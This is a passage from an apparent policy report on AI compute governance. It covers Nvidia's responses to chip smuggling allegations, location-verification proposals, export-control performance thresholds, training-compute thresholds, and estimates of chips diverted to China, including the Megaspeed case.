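Huang's denial became weaker as prosecutors brought cases. A June 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee contrasted his words with recent indictments. The letter also cited an allegation by Culper Research that China still accounted for more than 20 percent of Nvidia's computing revenue in its 2026 financial year. Culper is a short-seller, so it profits when a share price falls, and its figure combines illegal diversion with sales through Southeast Asian intermediaries.

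By October 2026 Nvidia no longer claimed that there was no evidence of diversion. Infobae reported that the company told MIT Technology Review that the authorities and the press had found only an insignificant amount compared with the computing power China already had. That statement covers only the cases that were found and doesn't address how many were missed.

### Off-switches and location checks

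In August 2025 Nvidia published a statement opposing kill switches, which let someone disable a chip remotely, and backdoors, which are hidden ways into a chip. The company wrote that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could use them too. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) also quotes Nvidia's claim that there is no such thing as a good secret backdoor.

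The security argument is serious, and supporters of compute governance make it themselves. But the Chip Security Act, introduced that May, would let officials find out where a chip is, not turn it off. As Transformer points out, locating a chip by timing its reply to a server requires neither a kill switch nor a backdoor. Nvidia still had some grounds for concern, because Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the act, had said in May that he also wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up.

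Nvidia also needed to reassure customers. China's internet regulator had questioned the H20's security the month before, and foreign buyers who distrust American chips may buy other chips. Transformer concludes that Nvidia saw backdoors and tracking as the same commercial problem, though they are different technologies.

Trade associations opposed tracking on technical grounds. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee with TechNet, a technology lobby group, and others. They called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full review of technical feasibility before Congress legislated. In March 2026 the SIA opposed the bill again and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

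Foster says Nvidia told him something different in private. He was a particle physicist who designed several chips before entering politics, and he discussed the bill's technical requirements with Nvidia's representatives. He told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that they reacted by saying "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put it in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia has not confirmed Foster's account, and Foster, as a sponsor, wants the bill to pass.

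Other evidence makes his account plausible. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". Researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s. Two people with direct knowledge of Google's operations told Reuters that Google already tracks the location of AI chips in its own data centres, though Google did not comment. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips. The company confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not discuss whether it could prevent smuggling.

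"Infeasible" is hard to defend as a description of the whole bill. According to Newsroom America, the draft would also let a chipmaker comply through two ordinary methods, data centre inspections or statements by the companies that own the chips. "Untested" is fairer, because Google's system tracks chips for an owner who wants to know where they are, and a demonstration on a few H100s does not show that the method works on a million chips whose owners may be trying to falsify their location.

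The disagreement about timing also has a technical basis. The act as introduced gave companies 180 days, while a major change to a chip's design takes two to three years. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group that supports location checks, thinks existing chips need only new firmware, which could take as little as six months and cost less than $1 million. If the institute is right, the two- to three-year estimate applies to future chips with stronger protections.

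The associations also wanted the technology proven "at a global deployment scale" before the act took effect. The Center for AI Safety rightly argues that this condition is nearly circular, because only the chipmakers and their customers can deploy the technology and the associations opposed requiring them to. Foster did not ask Nvidia why it had not deployed the technology voluntarily.

### The announcement of 30 November

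On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia will also continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery.

Nvidia also changed its position on the law. In July it had warned that a proposal to restrict shipments to Southeast Asia could have a material impact on its business. It later promised to apply BIS's new remote-access rules worldwide and supported legislation to give them a firm legal basis. It also expressed confidence that Congress and the administration would set "appropriate limits" on which chips could go to countries of concern and in what quantities, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. A Reuters report,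 carried by The Standard as *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, called this a notable shift for a company that had long resisted tighter controls.

The tracking requirement has large gaps. Nvidia did not announce a starting date or say which generations of chips it covers, as Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) points out, and it has not disclosed any penalties for customers who refuse. Nvidia said Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips, but even if these were all B300s, 100,000 would be little more than 1 percent of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's worldwide count. The requirement also applies only to neoclouds, while much of the reported smuggling involves distributors and shell companies that do not operate a cloud service.

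In the same announcement, Nvidia said that a new chief compliance officer would report to Huang and the board, and that the chief security officer and a new vice-president for national security would report to Huang alone. Reuters noted that this could raise concerns about how much power the chief executive holds. The board had set up its own committee on export controls two weeks earlier, and the compliance staff now also report to it.

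The timing suggests pressure from Congress mattered more than any technical discovery. Fleet Intelligence was already a year old. Huang had resigned on 12 November over relationships that included one with a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore customer under investigation for alleged smuggling. He had returned 11 days later and was due to face House investigators the day after the announcement. Congressional leaders were also deciding whether to put the Chip Security Act in the defence bill. A company that expects to be legally required to track chips has good reason to show that it can do so with its own tool.

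### What Huang told Congress

In his prepared statement to the House on 1 December, Huang said that Nvidia had sold no restricted chips to any customer that it "believed was diverting or would divert chips to China", and that to the best of his knowledge Megaspeed had not diverted any. Both assurances depend on what Nvidia believed or knew, so they could be true even if chips reached China without its knowledge. CBS News' *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing* gives the full text.

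Huang told the committee that Nvidia's chips go into computers built by other companies and then to data centres and cloud services, with "too many points of leakages" on the way. He also said he learned only afterwards that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in 2025, and that he did not know why, according to KPBS's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times when questioned* (2026).

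Two days later, Huang dropped his earlier denial before the Senate Banking Committee. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told its chairman, Tim Scott, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). He still maintained that Nvidia had never knowingly diverted chips or broken export law, and he attributed the smuggling to "our customers' customers' customer".

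This time he could also explain the ban on Megaspeed. Nvidia's inspectors had visited its sites, where computers often stayed in their boxes for weeks or months, and came to think Megaspeed didn't want them to look in all the boxes. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then stopped the sales. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed and was still investigating. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

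His account of the boxes is the most useful part of the testimony for anyone drafting a tracking rule. A chip in a box can't respond to a server or run monitoring software, so the inspectors could not have used Fleet Intelligence to check whether the boxes were full, and someone had to open them. Nvidia had enough leverage to stop selling to a customer that obstructed the inspection, and it did so, but apparently on suspicion and after many deliveries.

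It is less clear who at Nvidia was responsible for such decisions. According to lawmakers, Huang said Teter was in charge of export compliance, but Teter told them he was not, the Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* reports. Huang concluded that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and asked for a partnership between industry and government, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). He has a point, since Nvidia has no power to search a warehouse in Malaysia, but his conclusion is also convenient for Nvidia because it spreads the blame.

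### First access and the case for selling abroad

In his House statement, Huang said that America should always get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. Nvidia says it has always supported this. The GAIN AI Act would have written the first half of that principle into law, but Senator Jim Banks, the bill's sponsor, told Huang at the Senate hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat it. Huang had called the bill "detrimental" to the United States, but at the hearing he said that he did not recall the remark or know the bill's details, according to Eastland. Nvidia could support the principle and still think the bill a bad way to achieve it, but Huang could not explain what was wrong with the bill.

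His main argument for selling abroad deserves more weight. He told the House that restrictions on American suppliers can give Huawei a protected home market in which to grow, develop rival standards and eventually compete elsewhere. Huawei's rise within China fits this argument, but Beijing's pressure on companies to avoid foreign chips would have given Huawei some protection even without American controls.

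The argument also applies much better to sales bans than to tracking. A location check doesn't stop a lawful sale unless the buyer objects to being tracked. Chinese officials object, but it is harder to predict whether cloud companies in Malaysia or the Gulf will. Nvidia's new requirement will be the first large test.

Nvidia's new position puts less of its revenue at risk than it once would have. The company has told investors to expect no revenue from China, and in August it put its sales to Chinese data centres at close to zero, so further limits on direct sales would barely reduce its current revenue. Neoclouds elsewhere in Asia are more valuable to it. If one of them refuses to install Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia will have to choose between making the sale and keeping to its tracking policy.

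## Deciding which chips and how much computing to cover

Anyone drafting a compute rule must first decide what to count. American export controls mostly count the speed of chips, the EU's AI Act counts the computation in a training run, and Biden's 2023 executive order had separate limits for training runs and clusters. The choice determines who holds the figures a regulator needs and what a chip designer or cloud customer has to change to stay under the limit.

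### Five measures

| Measure | Formula | In its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Total processing performance (TPP) | 2 × peak multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions × bit length | Anyone can work it out from a data sheet |
| Performance density | TPP ÷ area of advanced logic silicon, in mm² | Catches small chips that buyers could combine |
| Networking speed | Data per second in and out of the chip, added up over all its links | Large training runs depend on it |
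| Cluster size | Number of chips × peak speed (or TPP) of each | An inspector can count chips without seeing any code |
| Training compute | 6 × parameters used per token × tokens, or chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds | Closest of the five to what a model can do |

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a job actually achieves.

The TPP formula starts with a 2 because a multiplication and an addition count as two operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) settled the formula in October 2023, after commenters pointed out that exporters could calculate the 2022 version in several ways. Exporters must use the highest speed the manufacturer advertises but leave out sparsity, a shortcut that skips zeros and can double the figure on a data sheet. If a chip has different ratings at different precisions, the highest one counts.

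That last choice matters for newer chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts Nvidia's B200 at 36,000 TPP and its B300 at 54,000. The difference comes from 4-bit arithmetic. The two chips are about equally fast at 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, which developers use for most training. A B300 therefore counts as 3.4 H100s under the export rules but about 2.3 by the 8-bit speeds that Epoch AI uses.

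### How Nvidia designed around the limits

The October 2022 rule required a licence only for chips that both scored at least 4,800 on the forerunner of TPP and could transfer at least 600 gigabytes of data per second to and from other chips, not counting memory. The data-transfer limit was a sensible way to single out chips suited to large training runs.

Nvidia's A100 reached both limits, on arithmetic speed and link speed. A month later Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, the same processor with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 it made the H800 by slowing the H100's links from 900 gigabytes per second to 400. The H800 did AI arithmetic as fast as the H100, at more than three times the 2022 limit, but needed no licence because its links were below the link-speed limit.

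DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in a main run of about 54 days. V3 consists of many sub-networks called experts, and only a few of them process each token. According to DeepSeek's technical report, its engineers restricted each token to experts on at most four machines, reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for moving data, and scheduled transfers to run during calculations. Reserving those units slowed training somewhat, so the H800's networking limit had an effect, but a small one compared with denying DeepSeek the chips.

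BIS dropped the networking test in October 2023 and put performance density in its place, as Mondaq (2023) describes. With a TPP limit alone, China could have bought a larger number of smaller chips that were just as powerful together. A density test catches these because a small chip with a modest TPP can still do a lot of computing per square millimetre. For data-centre chips bound for China, the limits were:

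| TPP | Performance density | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Licence |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Notify BIS before export |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Notify BIS before export |

Chips not designed or marketed for data centres were exempt if their TPP was below 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, exceeded that limit, so the company made a slightly slower version for China, the 4090D.

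Nvidia's next data-centre chip for China, the H20, used the H100's 814-square-millimetre processor with much of the arithmetic switched off. Its TPP was 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold. Dividing that by 814 gives a density of 2.9, just under the 3.2 threshold, so the chip needed neither a licence nor a notice. To stop companies from lowering a chip's density by padding it with extra silicon, BIS had excluded silicon made with older, flat transistors from the area. But switched-off circuits on a modern processor do count towards the area, so Nvidia could lower the density by disabling parts of the chip.

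The 2023 tests covered neither networking nor memory, and the H20 was strong in both. Its links ran at the H100's full 900 gigabytes per second, and its memory delivered 4,000 gigabytes per second against the H100's 3,350. Memory bandwidth matters most in inference, or running a trained model. A language model generates one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 70 gigabytes, which an H20 can read about 57 times a second and an H100 about 48 times. For a single user, the H20 could therefore generate text faster than a chip with more than six times its TPP. The H100 pulls ahead when it serves many users at once, because each read of the parameters then produces a token for every user and arithmetic becomes the bottleneck.

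When the government stopped H20 sales in April 2025, Nvidia told investors that the licence requirement also covered any chip matching the H20's memory bandwidth or networking speed. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) included memory bandwidth in the H200 rule, which covers chips below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. AMD's MI325X, one of the two chips that BIS gives as examples, has 20,919 TPP and 6,000 gigabytes per second, so BIS seems to have chosen the products first and then set the limits to fit them. Applicants must also report networking speed, memory capacity and peak power, for which the rule sets no limits. This is sensible because it may help BIS notice the next chip that performs well on a measure the rule doesn't limit.

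### What 12 million TPP amounts to

BIS went back to using TPP alone for its November 2026 limit on remote access. The limit is 12 million "aggregate TPP", which WilmerHale explains as the total TPP of all the advanced chips that companies from China and other embargoed places can use at one data centre, or at several that share work as a unit. WilmerHale calls this notably low, since the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a company export more than twice as much without a licence.

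National Law Review rates an H100 at 15,832 TPP. Dividing by 16 gives its speed on 16-bit numbers, about 990 trillion FLOP per second. A cluster at the limit can then do the following in a year, assuming 40 percent utilisation:

- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s
- 758 × 990 trillion ≈ 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second at peak
- 7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The 758 chips would need these times to reach well-known training totals:

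| Training run or legal threshold | FLOP | Time on 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Arcee's Trinity Large | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 50 days |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 4 months |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 13 months |
| Biden's 2023 order; California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Over 10 years |

A Chinese company could therefore stay just under the limit and still train a model of DeepSeek-V3's size nearly three times a year. With only one such cluster, it couldn't match a developer that trains at 10²⁶ FLOP.

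These figures depend heavily on how much of a chip's peak speed training achieves. DeepSeek achieved about 35 percent of the H800's peak 16-bit speed, but Arcee achieved only about a tenth of the B300's. At a tenth of peak speed, the 758 H100s would need well over a year to train DeepSeek-V3. The figures also depend on the type of chip. It takes only 223 B300s to exceed the limit, but because their rating is based on 4-bit arithmetic, they would do about a third less 16-bit training than the 758 H100s.

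A limit on TPP also doesn't depend on how long a customer uses the chips. A customer who rents 10,000 H100s for a week is far over the limit but gets only a quarter of the computing that 757 H100s provide in a year. A regulator worried about one large, quick project might accept that. If the concern is a company's total computing, the rule should count chip-hours, which cloud providers already record for billing.

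The 2023 order set a higher cluster threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second in one data centre with links faster than 100 gigabits per second. That is about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit speed, or more than 130 times the new limit. But the order did not specify the precision, so about 50,000 H100s would have met the threshold at 8-bit speed, or about 25,000 at 8-bit speed with sparsity. BIS's draft reporting rule of September 2024 excluded sparsity but still did not specify the precision, whereas TPP excludes sparsity and adjusts for precision.

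The order's cluster threshold was consistent with its training threshold. At 40 percent utilisation, a cluster of 100,000 H100s reaches 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month. A developer with 25,000 H100s would need about four months, and would have had to report the training run but not the cluster, if the cluster's capacity was measured at 16-bit speed.

A leaked draft of the Diffusion Rule shows officials trying to derive chip limits from a training threshold. According to Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked. Here's what you need to know* (2025), the draft stated that government experts expected models trained with 10²⁶ operations to make it significantly easier to threaten American security, for instance by helping non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction. The draft capped most countries at 507 million TPP for 2025, or about 32,000 H100s. Yet that many chips in one cluster could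 complete a 10²⁶ run in about three months, so the cap would not have ruled out the models that worried the drafters. Companies with approved security could build larger clusters, up to a maximum that rose over time to stay about a year behind the world's largest.

Proposals for international agreements differ even more. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight, four of which set numerical thresholds. Their thresholds for banning a training run range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The strictest proposal would ban a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's and regulate clusters of 16 or more H100s. Two others would regulate training runs only from 10²⁵ FLOP, but both would regulate a cluster as large as DeepSeek's.

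### For and against training thresholds

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend thresholds like the EU's, arguing that training compute is the best available first filter for deciding which models deserve a regulator's attention. More compute generally produces a more capable model, and more capable models can do more harm. Developers can calculate how much compute they will use before training starts, so a regulator can act before the model exists. Outsiders can check the amount, at least roughly, against the chips and time used. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold also spares small developers.

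Heim and Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk. In their scheme, a developer that crosses the threshold has to notify the regulator and test the model, and the results help determine which safety measures it needs. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) similarly says that compute thresholds are popular with lawmakers because they are an easy, though imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance.

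Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued the opposite in a 2024 essay, "On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy". She thinks the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, for a fixed threshold to work. She wrote that nobody had given a scientific justification for choosing 10²⁶. She also pointed out that some small models outperform much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, for example, beat the older Falcon 180B.

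The gap between the two models is a little smaller in FLOP than in parameters. Llama 3 8B has less than a twentieth of Falcon's parameters, but Meta trained it on about four times as much text, so it took about a fifth of the compute. A threshold between the two would still have covered only the weaker model, even though they were released only seven months apart. Compute is a better guide to capability among models from the same year, because their developers use similar methods.

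The disagreement narrows once the consequences of crossing the threshold are clear. If a developer faces only a notice requirement and some tests, including a harmless model does little harm, and Heim and Koessler's argument is strong. Hooker's argument is stronger for dangerous models below the threshold, because the filter misses them. Lawmakers have partly dealt with this problem by adding other criteria. The EU can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk, based on factors such as its capabilities and number of business users. Biden's order had a lower threshold, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. California applies its strictest duties only to developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

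It is harder to say whether a threshold should rise or fall. Raising it keeps the rule focused on the leading developers, but it has to fall if the rule is to keep covering models with a particular dangerous ability. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues that the EU raise its threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ and review it periodically. One practical reason to raise it is that Epoch AI had already identified more than 30 models above 10²⁵ by June 2025. The AI Act lets the European Commission change the threshold but contains no formula for setting it.

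### Better algorithms, distillation and inference

Estimates of how fast the threshold would have to fall vary widely. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites studies in which the compute needed for a given capability shrinks by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. After just over two years at the slow rate, or seven months at the fast rate, a cluster of 758 H100s could reproduce it with a year of training. A legislature could keep up with the slow rate by amending the threshold every year or two, but it could hardly keep up with the fast one. *The Closing Window* adds that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

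Regulators have to decide which kind of algorithmic progress to measure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) considers two: the fall in compute needed for a fixed capability, and the rise in capability from a fixed amount of compute. The first is what a regulator needs to track one dangerous ability, and the second helps in deciding what to require of everyone above 10²⁵ FLOP. The study did not have enough data to tell whether progress differs between small and large training runs. This gap is serious because a method that saves a lot of compute in a giant cluster may save much less in a small one.

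Heim and Koessler discuss an alternative called "effective compute," which multiplies the FLOP by an estimate of the training method's efficiency. A developer that doubled its efficiency would reach the threshold with half the FLOP. Anthropic used the idea in its 2023 safety policy, which required new tests each time effective compute grew fourfold. Effective compute works better inside a company than in law, because the efficiency estimate depends on trade secrets and on the tests used to compare models.

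Distillation also weakens thresholds. A developer trains a smaller model on answers produced by a stronger one, called the teacher. DeepSeek did this in January 2025 with about 800,000 examples, mostly from its R1 reasoning model, and one of the resulting models, with 32 billion parameters, beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several tests. The AI Act's recitals count computing spent on generating synthetic training data. On a plain reading, that includes producing the teacher's answers but not the much larger job of training the teacher. Counting the teacher's training would close this gap in principle, but it would also put many small models above the threshold, and a developer that rents access to someone else's model may not know how much compute was used to train it.

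The largest change since lawmakers chose these thresholds is the growth of inference, the computing a model uses to answer questions. A reasoning model can write out long chains of intermediate steps, or try a problem many times and choose the best answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability needing 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might need only 10²⁴ in one that does more work per question. A cluster of 758 H100s could finish the smaller training run in under six weeks. None of the threshold laws and orders reviewed in that paper imposes any duty tied to inference. It is uncertain how much training can be replaced by inference, and *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* cautions that the amount could differ between tasks.

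Defenders of compute rules can reply that a developer who uses less computing for training this way needs more of it for every answer. Offering such a model to millions of people takes a large cluster, which a regulator can find and count. The reply is weaker for a small group that needs only a few very good answers, for instance on how to make a weapon, because it could use a lot of computing on each.

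Limits on chips and clusters handle inference better than training thresholds do because they cover computing capacity however it is used. But TPP measures only arithmetic performance, and inference also depends on memory bandwidth. A cluster of 757 Nvidia H100s and one of 757 H200s both have a total TPP just under 12 million, yet the H200 cluster can serve considerably more users because its chips have over 40 percent more memory bandwidth.

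## Tracing chips after they are sold

An exporter can read a chip's rating off a data sheet, but finding the chip a year later means tracing it through several companies. Some data-centre owners buy directly from Nvidia, while others buy from a reseller or a server maker such as Super Micro, Dell or Gigabyte. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a trade with only a few major distributors, which mostly supply many small, scattered resellers.

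### The paper trail

| Step | Main records | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia sells the chip | Invoice, direct buyer | Nvidia |
| Server maker builds and sells the server | Serial numbers, purchase order, buyer's end-use statement, warranty | Server maker |
| Server leaves the United States | Export filing, licence if the rules require one | Exporter, BIS, US customs |
| Server travels | Air waybill or bill of lading, tracking data | Carrier |
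| Distributor and reseller pass it on | Invoices, stock records | Each company, often abroad |
| Server arrives | Customs declaration, warehouse receipt | Importing country, buyer |
| Data centre installs it | Inventory log, map of the racks | Data-centre operator |
| Owner resells it | Sales contract, export declaration if it crosses a border | Buyer and seller, country of export |

No one has a complete record of where sold chips are. BIS has licence applications and export filings, but these cover past shipments and don't show which chips are at a site today. Its ordinary record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs, but a small group of data centres that BIS has approved in advance must keep them and report twice a year.

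Chips are hardest to trace when they are resold. Under American law, Nvidia or a server maker isn't responsible for what a reseller does with the chips unless the company has "knowledge" of a planned diversion. A company that sees warning signs must ask questions, and it may not deliberately avoid the answers. A foreign reseller is also liable, but to prove a breach, American officials may need company records held in a country that has no obligation to hand them over.

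Transit countries can fill some of this gap. Malaysia has notified the World Trade Organization that it requires a licence to export advanced AI chips (WTO's *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026)). Smugglers can avoid the licence by lying about the goods. In June 2026, customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport seized 72 AI servers, worth $13 million, that were described in the paperwork as computer components (OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026)).

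Sometimes a record that helps trace chips turns up by accident. A company in Shanghai pledged a rack of Nvidia GB300 chips as collateral for a $14 million loan. Bloomberg's reporters looked up the rack's serial number in a public warranty database and traced it to the manufacturer, Gigabyte, according to Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia Pares Gains As Report Traces Shipment Of Restricted AI Blackwell Chips* (2026). Gigabyte says it complies with the law. The serial number did not identify who took the rack to Shanghai.

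### Estimating what gets through

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's computing power. The study combines two separate estimates, one based on chips that went missing outside China and the other on chips for sale inside it.

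The first estimate starts with allegations in indictments and news reports, which add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Almost 90 percent of that total comes from two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed. The study discounts the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then scales the result up to account for undetected smuggling. The median assumption is that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of all smuggling, a rate informed by evidence on tax evasion and corporate fraud. This gives a median estimate of 530,000.

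The result depends most on the detection rate. A quarter of 530,000 is about 130,000, so the model in effect counts a little under half of the alleged total as real. The same 130,000 would imply 1.3 million smuggled H100-equivalents if detection were 10 percent, and about 165,000 if it were 80 percent. Nobody has measured the rate. The study's main text gives a range of 10 to 80 percent, but a footnote gives 10 to 60.

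The second estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the chips each one sells. It assumes 38 to 150 dealers for 2024 and, for most of the period, annual sales of 204 to 12,000 chips per dealer. It also adds an amount for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The median is 700,000, with a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI then averages random draws from the two estimates, which makes the combined range narrower than either. This is reasonable if the estimates' errors are independent, but the estimates overlap. For example, some of the servers that reporters saw on sale in China may be the ones in the Super Micro indictment. The published range is therefore probably somewhat too narrow.

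Two other estimates offer only limited independent support for Epoch AI's. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. ChinaTalk started from the think tank's figure, and Epoch AI borrowed much of the think tank's dealer model, so a mistake in that model would affect all three estimates. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls China's total computing power "unknowable for any tight ranges", partly because smuggling is so opaque.

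Press reports in November 2026 gave much higher numbers. Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* attributes an estimate of about two million chips in 2024 and 2025 to Epoch AI. The April study estimates 466,000 chips, and its range goes up to about 1.1 million, so it can't be the source of the press figure. Until Epoch AI publishes a method for the larger number, the April estimate is safer to cite.

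SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China, but doesn't give a number of chips. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts this to as many as 1.5 million B200s by dividing by the power rating of the chip alone, which leaves out the power used by the rest of the server. An eight-chip H100 server draws about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.2 million H100s, which is still nearly twice Epoch AI's median. The number would be lower if the 1.5 gigawatts includes cooling.

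### What trade records add

C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, looked for individual transactions. It found in Chinese government records that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were usually a small part of a larger contract. It also used trade data to identify 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

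One Hong Kong importer handled $8.7 million of chips in one day in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Some declarations gave no weight or freight cost, or had suspiciously round values. An odd route can have an innocent explanation. For example, chips may go through Vietnam because it has plants that test them.

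These records are good evidence of the routes chips take, but they are a poor guide to how many are shipped. The 50 shipments are worth about half a percent of the $2.5 billion in servers at issue in the Super Micro case. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem, because it counted only chips that the documents named.

Import totals cover more of the trade but are harder to interpret. Fernholz cites Epoch AI data showing that Malaysia imported 275,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024 and 2025. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 between 2023 and November 2025. It may therefore account for nearly half of Malaysia's total, though it also had sites in Indonesia. High imports don't prove smuggling, because American companies such as Oracle are expanding in Malaysia and Chinese companies could legally rent chips there.

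| Method | What it can't see |
|---|---|
| Adding up allegations | Undetected smuggling; whether the missing chips reached China |
| Counting dealers in China | Buyers who import for themselves; how much each dealer really sells |
| Chinese procurement records | Private buyers; contracts that don't name the chip |
| Shipment records | Goods under a false description |
| Imports into Malaysia | Chips that leave again under a false description; who uses the ones that stay |

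Nvidia responds that known diversion is insignificant next to the computing power China already has. Whether that is right depends on which allegations are true. Epoch AI's figure of 282,000 H100-equivalents would be significant, at about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself. But the narrowest claim in the Super Micro indictment is that $510 million worth of servers went to China, which at the study's prices is roughly 29,000 H100-equivalents, or 2 to 3 percent of China's legal supply. Nvidia's description would be fair if those servers made up nearly all the diversion, but the evidence of a busy market in China suggests they did not.

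### Megaspeed and the missing 50,000

Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, shows that a supplier can inspect a customer repeatedly and still not know where the chips are. The company began as the overseas arm of a Chinese game developer, and its assets grew about ninety-fold in 2024 to almost $3 billion, according to ETV Bharat's *Megaspeed Says Alice Huang Left In 2025 As Company Conducts Internal Probe* (2026). Nvidia said it had confirmed that Megaspeed was based in Singapore and had no Chinese shareholders.

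In September 2024, American officials visited the Malaysian data centre of Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix and found some of the chips still in boxes. They suspected that the chips might be going to China but had no conclusive evidence, according to 聯合新聞網's *禁售的輝達AI晶片是否流向中國？*, a Taiwanese account of reporting by the New York Times. The Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025. The next month, federal agents made an in-person check at Megaspeed and Nvidia put it on a "no sell" list, according to a government statement quoted in Khaleej Times' *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports following Nvidia scandal* (2026).

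In November 2025 Nvidia told Bloomberg that its inventory checks on Megaspeed's chips had found everything where it should be. But its inspectors had catalogued only about 86,000 chips, while Bloomberg had trade records for at least 136,000. The 50,000-chip gap was in Nvidia's count of what Megaspeed had bought through server makers and other partners, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). The inspectors could therefore have found every chip on their list and still missed more than a third of the total.

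Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had since checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware, but it wouldn't say how many chips were there. Some may have been waiting for installation. Nvidia had told Washington that its earlier visits covered eight data-centre operators, but two of them told Bloomberg that they had no Megaspeed hardware.

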